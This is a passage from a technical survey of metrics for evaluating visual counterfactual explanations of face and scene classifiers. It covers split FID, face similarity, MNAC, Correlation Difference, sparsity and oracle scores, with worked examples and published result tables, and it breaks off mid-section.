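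DiME then reached 3.17 for smiles and 4.15 for age in 2022, roughly a tenfold improvement. Jeanneret and colleagues credit the diffusion model's ability to generate good images. They also note that DiME only partly covers the input with noise, so the coarse details survive, whereas the earlier methods compressed the whole image into a compact code and lost some of it. Keeping more of the original is useful, but it does not make the edited part more realistic.

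### Untouched pixels

A method that adds a smile can leave the hair, clothes and background as they were, so these areas match when researchers compare the edited photographs with their originals. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect FID of 0 without flipping any decisions. One that added invisible noise would flip decisions and probably still score close to 0. Jeanneret and colleagues called this a strong bias when they introduced ACE in 2023.

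The bias also makes experiments hard to interpret. DiME's FID rose from 20.2 to 23.2 when the method started from 70 steps of noise instead of 50. More noise erases more of the photograph, so the model has to redraw more of it. The higher FID could mean the redrawn faces look worse, or just that less of the original is left.

Some researchers had already looked for ways around this. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) compared 2,048 counterfactuals and reconstructions with 2,048 other test images. Augustin and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes into two groups and scored only edits that moved an image from one group to the other. They compared three methods:

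| Method | Average FID | Size of edits ($L_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| DVCE, their diffusion method | 17.6 | 12,799 |
| $l_{1.5}$-SVCE, an adversarial search on a robust classifier | 25.6 | 5,139 |
| Blended Diffusion, an image editor adapted to the task | 27.9 | 35,678 |

The method with the smallest edits did not get the best FID here, so leaving most of the image unchanged was no longer enough for the best score.

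### The number of images

The small validation subset on which Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME's components shows how much FID depends on the number of images. They list the following FIDs in different tables, apparently for a single run, since the flip rate, average pixel change and BKL are identical in all of them:

| Counterfactuals scored | FID |
|---|---|
| All successes (97.9% of the subset) | 20.51 |
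| As many as a variant with a 92.4% flip rate produced | 20.94 |
| As many as a variant with an 80.1% flip rate produced | 22.48 |
| As many as the least successful variant in the component tests produced | 50.20 |

The main results, from a larger set of images, give 3.17 for the same method and task.

The cause is sampling error. Two random samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean, and this difference raises the FID. For a feature with variance 1, the expected squared difference between the means of two samples of $N$ images is $2/N$, which is 0.02 for 100 images and 0.0002 for 10,000. If all 2,048 features had variance 1, these errors would add about 41 to the FID for 100 images and 0.4 for 10,000, before counting the errors in the covariances.

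This may also explain why, in DiVE's comparison, Progressive Exaggeration had a lower FID on all successes together (35.8) than on images the classifier confidently labeled smiling (46.9) or not smiling (56.3). The combined set is larger, but its mix of images is also different.

Jeanneret and colleagues averaged the score over equal-sized random draws and called the result FID⁺. The draws also give a margin of error. DiME's FID⁺ was 50.20 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so its lead over the variant that scored 50.51 is within that margin. But FID⁺ scores are comparable only within one table. Comparing DiME's 50.20 with the 29.4 reported for DiVE in another paper would lead to the wrong conclusion about which method makes better images.

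### One bad image, and people's opinions

FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it can stay low even when one edit is ruined and useless as an explanation to the person who receives it. Suppose 10,000 edits match their originals on a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one whose value moves from 0 to 10. The mean rises by 0.001 and the standard deviation by about 0.005, which gives an FID of about 0.00003.

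FID also ignores which edit belongs to which original, and Hvilshøj and colleagues found in 2021 that it can misrank methods on MNIST.

Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people whether the edited images looked realistic. The participants said yes for 52.2% of Blended Diffusion's images, 34.7% of DVCE's and 24.6% of the adversarial search's, even though Blended Diffusion had the worst FID of the three. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class. This is plausible, since Blended Diffusion sometimes produced images that had little to do with the original or the target. The study is small, but it shows that methods can rank differently by FID than by human judgments of realism.

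### Split FID

ACE's developers proposed a repair for the problem of untouched pixels. They split the dataset into two parts, make counterfactuals for one part and compute the FID between these and the real images of the other part. They repeat this ten times and take the mean:

$$\text{sFID} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \text{FID}(\text{CF}(A_r), B_r)$$

Here $A_r$ and $B_r$ are the two parts in repetition $r$, and $\text{CF}(A_r)$ is the set of counterfactuals made from $A_r$. The comparison never includes both a counterfactual and the image it was made from.

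Suppose a single feature has, by chance, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in half A, and mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.05 in half B. If a method leaves the images of A unedited, their FID is 0 against themselves and 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.0125 against B. The difference between the halves therefore gives split FID a floor above zero.

The next two example methods do edit. One keeps each photograph but leaves a faint artefact that raises the feature by 0.08. The other redraws every face from scratch so perfectly that its output is like a fresh sample of real photographs, about as far from A and B as A and B are from each other. The split scores below are averages over both directions, A against B and B against A.

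| Edits | FID against own originals | Split FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Same photograph with an artefact | 0.0064 | 0.0189 |
| New, perfectly realistic face | about 0.0125 | about 0.0125 |

Ordinary FID gives the artefact a better score than the perfect face, and split FID reverses the order. Averaging over both directions matters because, in the direction from A to B alone, the artefact happens to move the images towards B, and they score 0.0029, better than unedited photographs.

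The example also shows that, even after splitting, unedited images score as well as any method can expect to, because they are real photographs. Splitting removes the advantage of being compared with the very same pictures, but a method that flips decisions with invisible noise would probably still score close to the floor. With more images, the halves become more alike, the floor falls towards zero, and the split and ordinary scores converge.

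ACE's developers tested their score on different versions of their own method. Pre-CE is the image straight after the adversarial search, before any clean-up. F-CE passes that image through the diffusion model once more, using all the denoising steps, and FR-CE does the same with fewer steps. The full ACE method also restores the original pixels outside the edited region. The gap in this table is sFID minus FID:

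| Version | Smile: FID | Smile: sFID | Smile: gap | Age: FID | Age: sFID | Age: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-CE | 1.87 | 4.63 | 2.76 | 3.93 | 6.71 | 2.78 |
| FR-CE | 8.31 | 10.30 | 1.99 | 7.10 | 9.09 | 1.99 |
| F-CE | 2.64 | 4.61 | 1.97 | 4.23 | 6.20 | 1.97 |
| ACE | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.70 | 2.08 | 4.62 | 2.54 |

Pre-CE has a better FID than F-CE on both tasks but a worse sFID. Jeanneret and colleagues take this to confirm the bias, since the Pre-CE images contain visible artefacts that the diffusion model later removes. But on the smile task the sFIDs differ by only 0.02, and the table gives no spread over the ten repetitions. The difference of 0.51 on the age task is more convincing. The two versions also flipped different shares of the images (99.8% and 93.4% for smiles), so the scores cover slightly different sets of photographs.

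The gaps are better evidence than the change in ranking. They are close to 2.0 for the two versions that redraw the whole image and between 2.5 and 2.8 for the two that keep many original pixels. Comparing edits with their own originals seems to have given the versions that copy pixels an advantage of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points.

The correction also narrows ACE's lead in realism over DiME, which redraws the whole image. For smiles on CelebA, the better version of ACE led by 1.90 points in FID (1.27 against 3.17) but by about half as much, 0.92, in sFID (3.97 against 4.89).

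On CelebA-HQ the changes are larger. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, introduced ECED, which finds the region that matters most to the classifier and tries to preserve everything else. They compared it with the figures that ACE's developers had published. For the age task these are:

| Method | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|
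| ACE with $L_1$ distance | 5.31 | 21.7 |
| ECED | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| ACE with $L_2$ distance | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |

ECED falls from second place to last, as expected for a method that copies the background. The comparison is not controlled, because ECED explained a different classifier than the other methods did.

The sFIDs on CelebA-HQ are much higher than those on CelebA, probably in large part because the floor is higher. Luu and colleagues used a validation set of 2,000 images. Halving it leaves about 1,000 images on each side, fewer than the 2,048 features whose covariances FID has to estimate. If researchers also published the floor, which is the split FID of the unedited photographs, readers could see how far above it each method lies.

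The procedure also varies between papers. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes splitting the data once, computing FID in both directions and averaging the two scores, but does not mention repeating this ten times. Luu and colleagues warn that the result depends on the particular split. Small differences in score between papers therefore don't show which method is better.

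### Three scores called sFID

The abbreviation "sFID" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In work on counterfactuals, it usually means split FID, which Weng and colleagues report alongside ordinary FID. In work on image generation, it usually means spatial FID, which uses features from an earlier Inception layer that retain information about position. Spatial FID can detect a misplaced mouth that ordinary FID's pooled features miss, but it doesn't prevent edited images from being compared with their own originals.

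The third meaning of sFID appears in the C-VCE paper of July 2026, where Oueslati and colleagues define it as a "sliding-window FID" for local image quality. They add that it splits the samples into subsets and compares local windows. C-VCE scored 11.42 and L-DVCE 11.65. When the researchers pushed L-DVCE towards a flip rate of 100%, its score rose above 24. These scores are comparable with each other, but not with ACE's 3.97.

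### Densities, detectors and other networks

Some researchers would drop realism scores, while others have tried to find better ones. One approach is to estimate how probable an edited image is among real images of the target class. This gives each image its own score and follows the threshold version of the definition, which requires the density $q_{y'}(x')$ to be high enough.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) do this in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, which introduces a method called PLACE. A normalizing flow is a network made only of reversible steps. It turns complicated data into a simple distribution with a known formula, and because every step is reversible, the density of the original data follows exactly:

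$$\log p(z' \mid y') = \log p_0(F(z') \mid y') + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial F}{\partial z'} \right|$$

$F$ is the flow, $p_0$ is the simple distribution for the target class, and the last term corrects for how much $F$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z'$. PLACE applies the flow to an autoencoder's code $z'$ rather than to the pixels. Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared it on CelebA smiles with two other methods that search through such codes, and all three flipped every image:

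| Method | Log density (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | −1909 | 442.67 |
| PLACE | −1951 | 124.27 |
| CLARITY | −2210 | 105.01 |

The two scores rank the methods in opposite orders. REVISE has the highest density but an FID of 442.67, a level at which Heusel and colleagues' sample images are far from passing as photographs. High density does not guarantee a typical image. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log density peaks at the centre, about 500 above its value at a typical sample, yet almost no samples fall near the centre. A code with a very high density may therefore decode to something unlike any real face. The flow also does not evaluate the decoded picture. Either problem could explain the result for REVISE.

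PLACE also maximises this density while it searches for an edit, so the score is biased towards it. On MNIST it got the best value, −120.7, against −134.1 for CLARITY and −135.7 for REVISE. The 2021 paper on hierarchical autoencoders had a similar problem. Its method artificially lowered one possible measure of plausibility, so the researchers did not use that measure as evidence and used FID instead.

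A cruder check is to count the edited images that are no longer recognisable as faces. Oueslati and colleagues ran a standard face detector on the edited photographs, and it failed on 2.44% of those from C-VCE and 3.84% of those from L-DVCE. Unlike FID, this check identifies the individual images that went wrong. But it works only for faces and catches only severe damage. L-DVCE sometimes produced glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin, and a detector may well still find a face in an image with both. The rates would also be easier to judge alongside the detector's failure rate on the unedited photographs.

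Another possible fix is to keep the Fréchet distance but replace the Inception network. Inception was trained on ImageNet, which has very few classes about people, so its features may capture little of what makes a face look wrong. Researchers who study image generation have proposed using features from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, or DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images.

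Recent work on counterfactuals shows little sign of moving away from FID. Luu and colleagues report FID and split FID, Lenkiewicz and colleagues report ordinary FID beside their density, and Oueslati and colleagues use their windowed version of FID. None of them reports a realism score based on CLIP or DINOv2. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which explains networks that predict a number instead of a class, also measures realism by the FID between the input images and their own counterfactuals.

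## Minimality on faces: identity and attribute scores since 2020

Adding a smile to a face and adding a smudge can produce the same pixel distance. Since 2020, researchers who test their methods on faces have therefore also used trained networks to measure minimality. Some scores measure whether the edited image still shows the same person, and others count how many of that person's other features changed.

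### Face verification accuracy

The face verification accuracy (FVA) goes back to *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* by Singla and colleagues. For DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues computed it in four steps:

1. Feed the original and the counterfactual to a network that learned to recognise people from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs that covers many poses and ages.
2. Take the feature vector that the network produces for each picture.
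3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
4. If it is above 0.5, count the pair as the same person.

With $v(\cdot)$ for the feature vector and $N$ for the number of successful counterfactuals, the score is

$$\text{FVA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(v(x_i), v(x'_i)) > 0.5\right]$$

These are the published values on CelebA, in percent. The FS columns give the same similarity without the threshold. STEEX is a GAN-based method from 2021, and the two versions of ACE penalise different pixel distances during the search.

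| Method | Smile: FVA | Smile: FS | Age: FVA | Age: FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 85.3 | – | 72.2 | – |
| DiVE | 97.3 | – | 98.2 | – |
| STEEX | 96.9 | – | 97.5 | – |
| DiME | 98.3 | 0.729 | 95.3 | 0.671 |
| ACE with $L_1$ | 99.9 | 0.874 | 99.6 | 0.782 |
| ACE with $L_2$ | 99.9 | 0.867 | 99.6 | 0.797 |

FVA can still expose a method that turns people into someone else, as it did when DiVE ran for longer. But at 99.9% only one smile edit in a thousand fails the test, which leaves later methods almost no room to do better. Jeanneret and colleagues argued in the ACE paper that a yes-or-no answer is too coarse for comparing a picture with a lightly edited copy of itself. They dropped the threshold and averaged the similarities, which gives the face similarity (FS):

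$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(v(x_i), v(x'_i))$$

On smiles, DiME and ACE differ by only 1.6 points in FVA, but their FS values, 0.729 and 0.874, are clearly different. A similar measure had already appeared in 2021, when *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* compared methods by the cosine distance between feature vectors from a VGGFace2 network.

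FS is an average, so it can hide individual failures that FVA counts by applying a threshold. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced TIME, which edits images with the image generator Stable Diffusion and needs only the classifier's predictions. On the age task of CelebA-HQ, TIME's FS was close to DiME's (0.628 and 0.660), but its FVA was much lower (79.3% and 95.0%). About one in five of TIME's edits fell below the threshold, compared with one in twenty of DiME's. A few very poor edits can produce this pattern. If eight edits have a similarity of 0.70 and two have 0.35, the FS is 0.63 and the FVA is 80%, whereas ten edits at 0.63 have the same FS and an FVA of 100%.

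Face recognition is also an odd tool for finding unwanted changes, because a network that recognises people across poses and ages has learned to discount much of what varies between two photographs of one person, such as hairstyle and background. ACE's developers compared four stages of their method on CelebA. Some altered people's hair and one left visible artefacts, but the FS was about 0.87 for all four.

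An FS should also be reported with the flip rate. TIME flipped 30.1% of smile decisions with an FS of 0.896 at its weakest settings, and 95.0% with an FS of 0.631 at its strongest.

### Similarity for pictures without faces

For traffic scenes and other pictures, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the face network with SimSiam, which is trained without labels to produce similar feature vectors for two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph. The SimSiam similarity, or S³, is the average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of each original and its counterfactual. Because SimSiam is trained to discount colour changes, an edit that only recolours something may lower S³ very little.

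To check the new score, Jeanneret and colleagues computed FS and S³ on CelebA-HQ, where both apply, and included random pairs of photographs as a baseline. Pre-CE is ACE's image immediately after the adversarial search.

| Compared with the original | Smile: FS | Smile: S³ | Age: FS | Age: S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-CE | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.830 | 0.987 |
| ACE | 0.894 | 0.988 | 0.774 | 0.942 |
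| DiME | 0.673 | 0.940 | 0.660 | 0.938 |
| Random other photograph | 0.265 | 0.434 | 0.265 | 0.434 |

The rows rank in the same order in every column, which Jeanneret and colleagues take as evidence that the two scores are equivalent on faces. The evidence is thin, because any reasonable similarity score would rank random pairs last, and two of the other three rows are stages of the same method. The gaps between rows also differ in size across the two scores. On the age task, ACE leads DiME by 0.115 in FS but by only 0.004 in S³.

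The random pairs also provide a baseline for each score. Two unrelated photographs have an FS of 0.265, so DiME's 0.673 is a little over halfway from an unrelated photograph to an identical one. In S³, where unrelated photographs score 0.434, the same edits are 89% of the way. On BDD100k, a set of traffic scenes, the S³ was 0.997 for the better version of ACE, 0.946 for DiME and 0.765 for TIME. The TIME paper says that the method changes most of the scene, which fits its low score. But dashcam pictures resemble one another, so a random pair of them could score well above 0.434, and without that baseline it is hard to tell how bad 0.765 is.

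Pre-CE comes first on both scores even though it is the version with visible artefacts. Neither score measures realism, and the later stages of ACE, which clean up the image, also move it further from the original. Invisible noise would probably score even higher. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out face similarity and all other proximity scores because they reward edits that spread many small changes over the picture.

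They also dropped LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. FS and S³ compare one vector per picture. LPIPS compares features at every position and in several layers of a network:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(x')\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi^l_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, which has $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns. The weights $w_l$ multiply the features one by one. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS distance therefore roughly follows what people notice. Because it compares features at each position, it also picks up changes to the background.

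When LPIPS is used to measure minimality, lower is better. DiME's developers instead used it to measure how varied a method's explanations are. They edited each photograph five times and averaged the LPIPS between the results, so higher was better. DiME scored 0.213 and DiVE 0.044. ACE later scored only 0.110, and its developers objected that DiME's variety comes partly from changes to regions that should stay the same, such as the background.

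### Counting changed attributes

The FVA does not show whether a smile edit also removed someone's glasses. CelebA's labels make it possible to check. DiVE's developers trained an attribute predictor, a network that reads the 40 labelled attributes off a face, and counted how many of its answers changed between the original and the edit. They argued that a user can more easily act on an explanation that changes few attributes. The average count is now known as MNAC, the mean number of attributes changed. In the supplement to the TIME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues write it as follows, here in the notation used so far:

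$$\text{MNAC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a} \mathbf{1}\left[O_a(x'_i) \neq O_a(x_i)\right]$$

$O_a$ is the predictor's yes-or-no answer for attribute $a$, and lower is better. Suppose the predictor gives these probabilities for a photograph to which a method has added a smile:

| Attribute | Original | Counterfactual | Counts as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.10 | 0.95 | yes |
| High cheekbones | 0.30 | 0.80 | yes |
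| Mouth slightly open | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.95 | 0.60 | no |
| Young | 0.97 | 0.96 | no |

The first edit has a count of 3. If a second edit changes only the smile, its count is 1, and the MNAC over both is 2. An attribute counts as changed only if its score crosses 0.5, so the mouth counts after a shift of 0.04 but the lipstick does not after a shift of 0.35.

The formula does not specify whether the sum includes the target attribute, which is supposed to change, but the published code includes it. The *compute_MNAC.py* scripts of both DiME and ACE compare all of the predictor's outputs with 0.5 and add up the differences. A perfect smile edit that changes nothing else therefore scores 1. A score of 0 is possible only if the predictor does not detect the smile change, as might happen with invisible noise.

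These are the published values:

| Method | CelebA: smile | CelebA: age | CelebA-HQ: smile | CelebA-HQ: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | – | 4.58 | 7.41 | 6.76 |
| DiVE, 100 steps | 4.63 | 4.27 | – | – |
| STEEX | 4.11 | 3.44 | 5.27 | 5.63 |
| DiME | 3.72 | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| ACE with $L_1$ | 2.94 | 3.20 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| ACE with $L_2$ | 2.77 | 2.94 | 1.87 | 1.92 |

The trend is steadily downwards, but some comparisons in the table are unreliable. ACE's code loads a different attribute predictor for each dataset, so DiME's drop from 3.72 to 2.63 does not show that it edits high-resolution faces more sparingly. The DiVE paper gives 4.81 for the basic version of its method, and the 4.58 that later papers list as DiVE's value is for a variant.

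### What the attribute predictor gets wrong

Some of the counted changes are probably accidental. With $L_1$ distance, ACE's MNAC for smiles on CelebA-HQ is 1.56. If the target attribute accounts for 1, the other 39 together account for 0.56, so each changes in about 1.4% of images on average. If redrawing the skin with a diffusion model changed the predictor's output at that rate, it would account for the entire 0.56. Counting the changes in photographs that the diffusion model redraws without steering would show how large this effect is.

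The DiVE paper gives two reasons to trust its predictor. The predictor starts from a VGGFace2 network, which had learned a different task from far more data than the explained classifier and was therefore less likely to share the classifier's biases. Its answers also correlate significantly with people's. But the predictor is then trained on CelebA's labels, and can pick up the same regularities in them as the explained classifier. If most smiling people in the dataset have high cheekbones, for instance, the predictor may report high cheekbones partly because it detects a smile.

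MNAC doesn't count changes to features that have no label. ACE's counterfactuals suggested that the CelebA-HQ age classifier associates frowning with being old. Jeanneret and colleagues tested this by photographing a person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed from "young" to "old". None of the 40 labels is for frowning, so an edit that only added a frown could have an MNAC of 0 or 1.

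Other changes count as several attribute changes. CelebA has separate labels for "no beard", "goatee", "mustache", "sideburns" and "5 o'clock shadow", so shaving one man could change all five.

### DiME's objection

Jeanneret and colleagues, who developed DiME, raised a more basic problem with MNAC. People want counterfactuals partly because they can reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that merely tends to occur with the right answer. The researchers imagined two methods, one that reveals every spurious correlation the classifier has learned and one that can edit only the main feature. The first is more informative but gets a worse MNAC because it changes more attributes. The researchers raised the same concern about the Label Variation Score, a related measure from 2021.

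The ACE paper later reported a case of this kind. Its edits suggested that the smile classifier responds to high cheekbones and red cheeks. On real photographs, the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. "High cheekbones" and "rosy cheeks" are both CelebA labels, so a counterfactual that showed the user these two changes as well as the smile could have an MNAC of 3, while one that changed only the mouth would have an MNAC of 1.

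The DiVE paper reports numbers that support the same conclusion. For an age classifier, it also reports the share of "non-trivial" edits, which reveal a shortcut because they flip the classifier's prediction although the attribute predictor detects no change in age.

| Method | Attributes changed | Non-trivial edits |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| DiVE, best variant | 4.58 | 51.1% |
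| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| xGEM+, an older method with DiVE's autoencoder design | 6.92 | 18.6% |

The method that changes the fewest attributes reveals the fewest shortcuts, but xGEM+, which changes the most attributes, is also poor at revealing them.

### The Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed to replace the count with a comparison. Attributes that go together in the dataset should also change together in the edits. For an edited photograph, they define the signed change of attribute $a$ as

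$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(x') - O_a(x)$$

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. For a target attribute $q$, such as the smile, they compute the correlation $c^M_{qa}$ between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ over all successful counterfactuals. They then compare it with $c_{qa}$, the correlation between the two labels in the dataset, and add up the differences:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \right|$$

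This is the Correlation Difference (CD), and lower is better. For smiles on CelebA, DiME had a CD of 2.30 and an MNAC of 3.72, while the longer run of DiVE had a CD of 2.36 and an MNAC of 4.63. DiME is thus 20% better on MNAC but less than 3% better on CD, and Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that MNAC misleadingly makes DiME look like the clear winner. Even the small gap in CD is uncertain, because the ACE paper lists DiVE's value as 2.34.

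CD and MNAC can also rank methods in opposite orders. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the MNAC is 1.56 for ACE with $L_1$, 1.87 for ACE with $L_2$ and 2.63 for DiME, while the CDs are 2.61, 2.21 and 1.82. Jeanneret and colleagues noted an advantage for DiME on that dataset only for CD and COUT, a score based on the classifier's confidence.

### A test of CD with lipstick

CD is a better score than MNAC only if the correlations in the dataset are the right target. They may not be, because the explanations are meant to reveal what the classifier has learned, and $c_{qa}$ comes only from the labels. A classifier can ignore a correlation in its training data or rely on it far more heavily than the data justify.

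Lipstick and smiling are the DiVE paper's example of a spurious correlation in CelebA. Suppose that half the people in a dataset are smiling, and that 60% of the smiling people and 40% of the others wear lipstick. The correlation between the two labels is then 0.2. Suppose also that the explained classifier looks only at the shape of the mouth. Three methods each edit 100 photographs, adding a smile to 50 and removing one from 50:

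| Method | Photographs in which lipstick changes | Correlation with the change of smile | Lipstick's share of the CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshapes the mouth; lipstick changes only by accident, in either direction | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sometimes adds lipstick with a smile or removes it with one | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Swaps in a random real person from the target class | about 52 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In the second row, lipstick and smile change in the same direction in 4 of 100 photographs, which gives a covariance of 0.04. The standard deviations are 1 for the smile and 0.2 for the lipstick, so the correlation is 0.04/(1 × 0.2), or 0.2, the same as in the dataset.

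The method in the first row describes this classifier most faithfully but gets the worst value. The method in the second row gets a perfect value even though it wrongly suggests that lipstick matters. Even a method that replaces the person altogether, as edit C does in the smile example, gets a better value than the faithful method. MNAC would detect the replacement, because lipstick then changes in about half the photographs, but it would not distinguish between the first two methods.

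CD also goes wrong in the opposite case, when the classifier relies heavily on lipstick. A faithful method might then change lipstick along with the smile in 64 of the 100 photographs, which raises the correlation to 0.8 and lipstick's share of the CD to 0.6. A method that faithfully shows the classifier's reliance on a correlation therefore scores worse as the classifier exaggerates that correlation more.

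CD would serve its purpose better if it used the classifier's own predictions for the target attribute instead of the dataset's labels. It would still be imperfect, because if lipstick and smiles occur together in the photographs, a classifier that relies only on the mouth will still predict "smiling" more often for people with lipstick.

The correlation is also undefined for an attribute that never changes, because its $\delta_a$ is always 0. A method that edited only the smile would have no CD at all until someone chose a value for these cases. If an attribute changes in only a few photographs, one or two of them can determine the correlation.

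### How much of CD comes from the image generator

If CD measured how well a method reveals the classifier's correlations, then processing the edits without consulting the classifier should not improve it much. Jeanneret and colleagues happen to have tested this when they compared the stages of ACE on CelebA:

| Version | Smile: MNAC | Smile: CD | Age: MNAC | Age: CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-CE | 3.48 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 3.17 |
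| FR-CE | 3.43 | 1.68 | 3.13 | 2.66 |
| F-CE | 3.16 | 1.56 | 3.53 | 3.04 |
| ACE | 2.94 | 1.73 | 2.94 | 2.82 |

An extra pass through the diffusion model, without the classifier, turns Pre-CE into FR-CE or F-CE. For smiles, FR-CE changes almost as many attributes as Pre-CE (3.43 against 3.48), but its CD is 45% lower. Both versions flip more than 99% of the decisions, so they cover nearly the same photographs.

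Jeanneret and colleagues take this as evidence that the diffusion model captures the dependencies between attributes. This helps image quality but makes CD less reliable as a measure, because the model learned from real faces which features go together and appears to move the edits towards those combinations whatever the classifier relies on. Another possible explanation is that artefacts left by the adversarial search cause errors in the attribute predictor, and CD improves because the extra pass removes them. Neither explanation involves the classifier being explained.

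The other results are less clear. On the age task, FR-CE is lower than Pre-CE on both scores, while F-CE has nearly the same CD as Pre-CE. The full ACE method, which restores original pixels, has a lower MNAC than FR-CE on both tasks but a slightly higher CD, as expected if redrawing the face helps lower CD. But on CelebA-HQ, restoring the pixels raised the CD for ACE with $L_1$ and lowered it for ACE with $L_2$.

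### Sparsity in a semantic space

MNAC treats every change as all or nothing. In 2025, Bender and colleagues proposed a score that uses the size of each change, along with a new method called the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). It puts their preference for one clear change over many faint ones into numbers. For faces, they take the attribute predictor's 40 raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. With $\Delta$ for the list of differences between the original's outputs and the edit's,

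$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry. The score is 1 if only one attribute moves and 0 if all of them move equally. In 2026, Bender and colleagues switched to a different formula, the Hoyer sparsity:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\Delta\|_1 / \|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. This score also runs from 0 to 1 and has the same two extremes, but it gives different values in between. Suppose that a smile edit moves four features, "smiling" by 4, "high cheekbones" by 2, "mouth slightly open" by 2 and "wearing lipstick" by 1:

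- With the 2025 formula, the average of 2, 2 and 1 is 1.67. Dividing by 4 gives 0.42, so the sparsity is 0.58.
- With the 2026 formula, the changes add up to 9 and their Euclidean length is $\sqrt{16 + 4 + 4 + 1} = 5$. The ratio is 1.8 and $\sqrt{4}$ is 2, so the sparsity is (2 − 1.8)/(2 − 1) = 0.20.

Neither score depends on the 0.5 threshold that distorts MNAC, but both depend only on the relative sizes of the changes. Dividing all four changes by 100 leaves the sparsity at 0.58 or 0.20, so an edit too faint to notice can score as well as a clear one.

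The two papers also use different features. For a classifier of blond hair, the 2026 version uses only two, blondness and maleness, so a change of age or expression has no effect except through these. The same four methods appear in both papers, with these sparsity scores in percent:

| Method | 2025: 40 features | 2026: two features |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 79.3 | 29.5 |
| ACE | 75.8 | 46.7 |
| DiME | 72.3 | 47.4 |
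| FastDiME, the faster version of DiME | 72.2 | 35.3 |

SCE falls from first place to last. The explained classifiers differ, as well as the formula and the features. For the 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier on photographs in which sex almost always predicted hair colour, and it learned to use both. They explain that an edit that changes only one cue leaves the other consistent with the original class, so the decision may or may not flip. An edit that changes both flips it reliably but is not sparse. SCE's low score may therefore partly reflect edits that changed both features this classifier uses, the same problem DiME's developers had found in MNAC.

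DiDAE, the new method in the 2026 paper, had the highest sparsity on this task, at 61.1%. Bender and colleagues warn that the comparison favours DiDAE, because they used the same CelebA annotations to set its editing directions and to train the network that measures the changes.

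## Asking a second classifier, from 2021

The flip rate counts an edit as a success even if it only adds invisible noise. In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed also giving the edited picture to a second classifier. If the edit has really turned a closed mouth into a smile, other smile classifiers should also label the face "smiling", but they probably won't if the edit only exploits quirks in the first network's weights.

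This reasoning assumes that tiny adversarial changes are specific to one model, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that changes designed on an ordinary network to produce a chosen label were largely ineffective on other networks. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) points out that adversarial examples transfer between networks with different architectures and separately collected training data. Causing another network to make some mistake is easier than causing it to give a particular wrong label, but a smile classifier has only one wrong label to give, so any mistake produces that label. The assumption may therefore be weakest for two-label face classifiers, where researchers use these scores most.

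### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a label oracle, a second classifier that learns from the dataset's labels independently of the explained classifier. With $o$ for the label oracle and $N$ for the number of edits that changed the explained classifier's label, the oracle score is

$$\text{Oracle} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) = o(x'_i)\right]$$

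Higher is better. Because only successful flips count, the selection effect applies here too.

The Label Variation Score (LVS) is for datasets such as CelebA that have several labels per picture. It uses a separate oracle $o_l$ for each label $l$ and measures how far that oracle's probabilities move:

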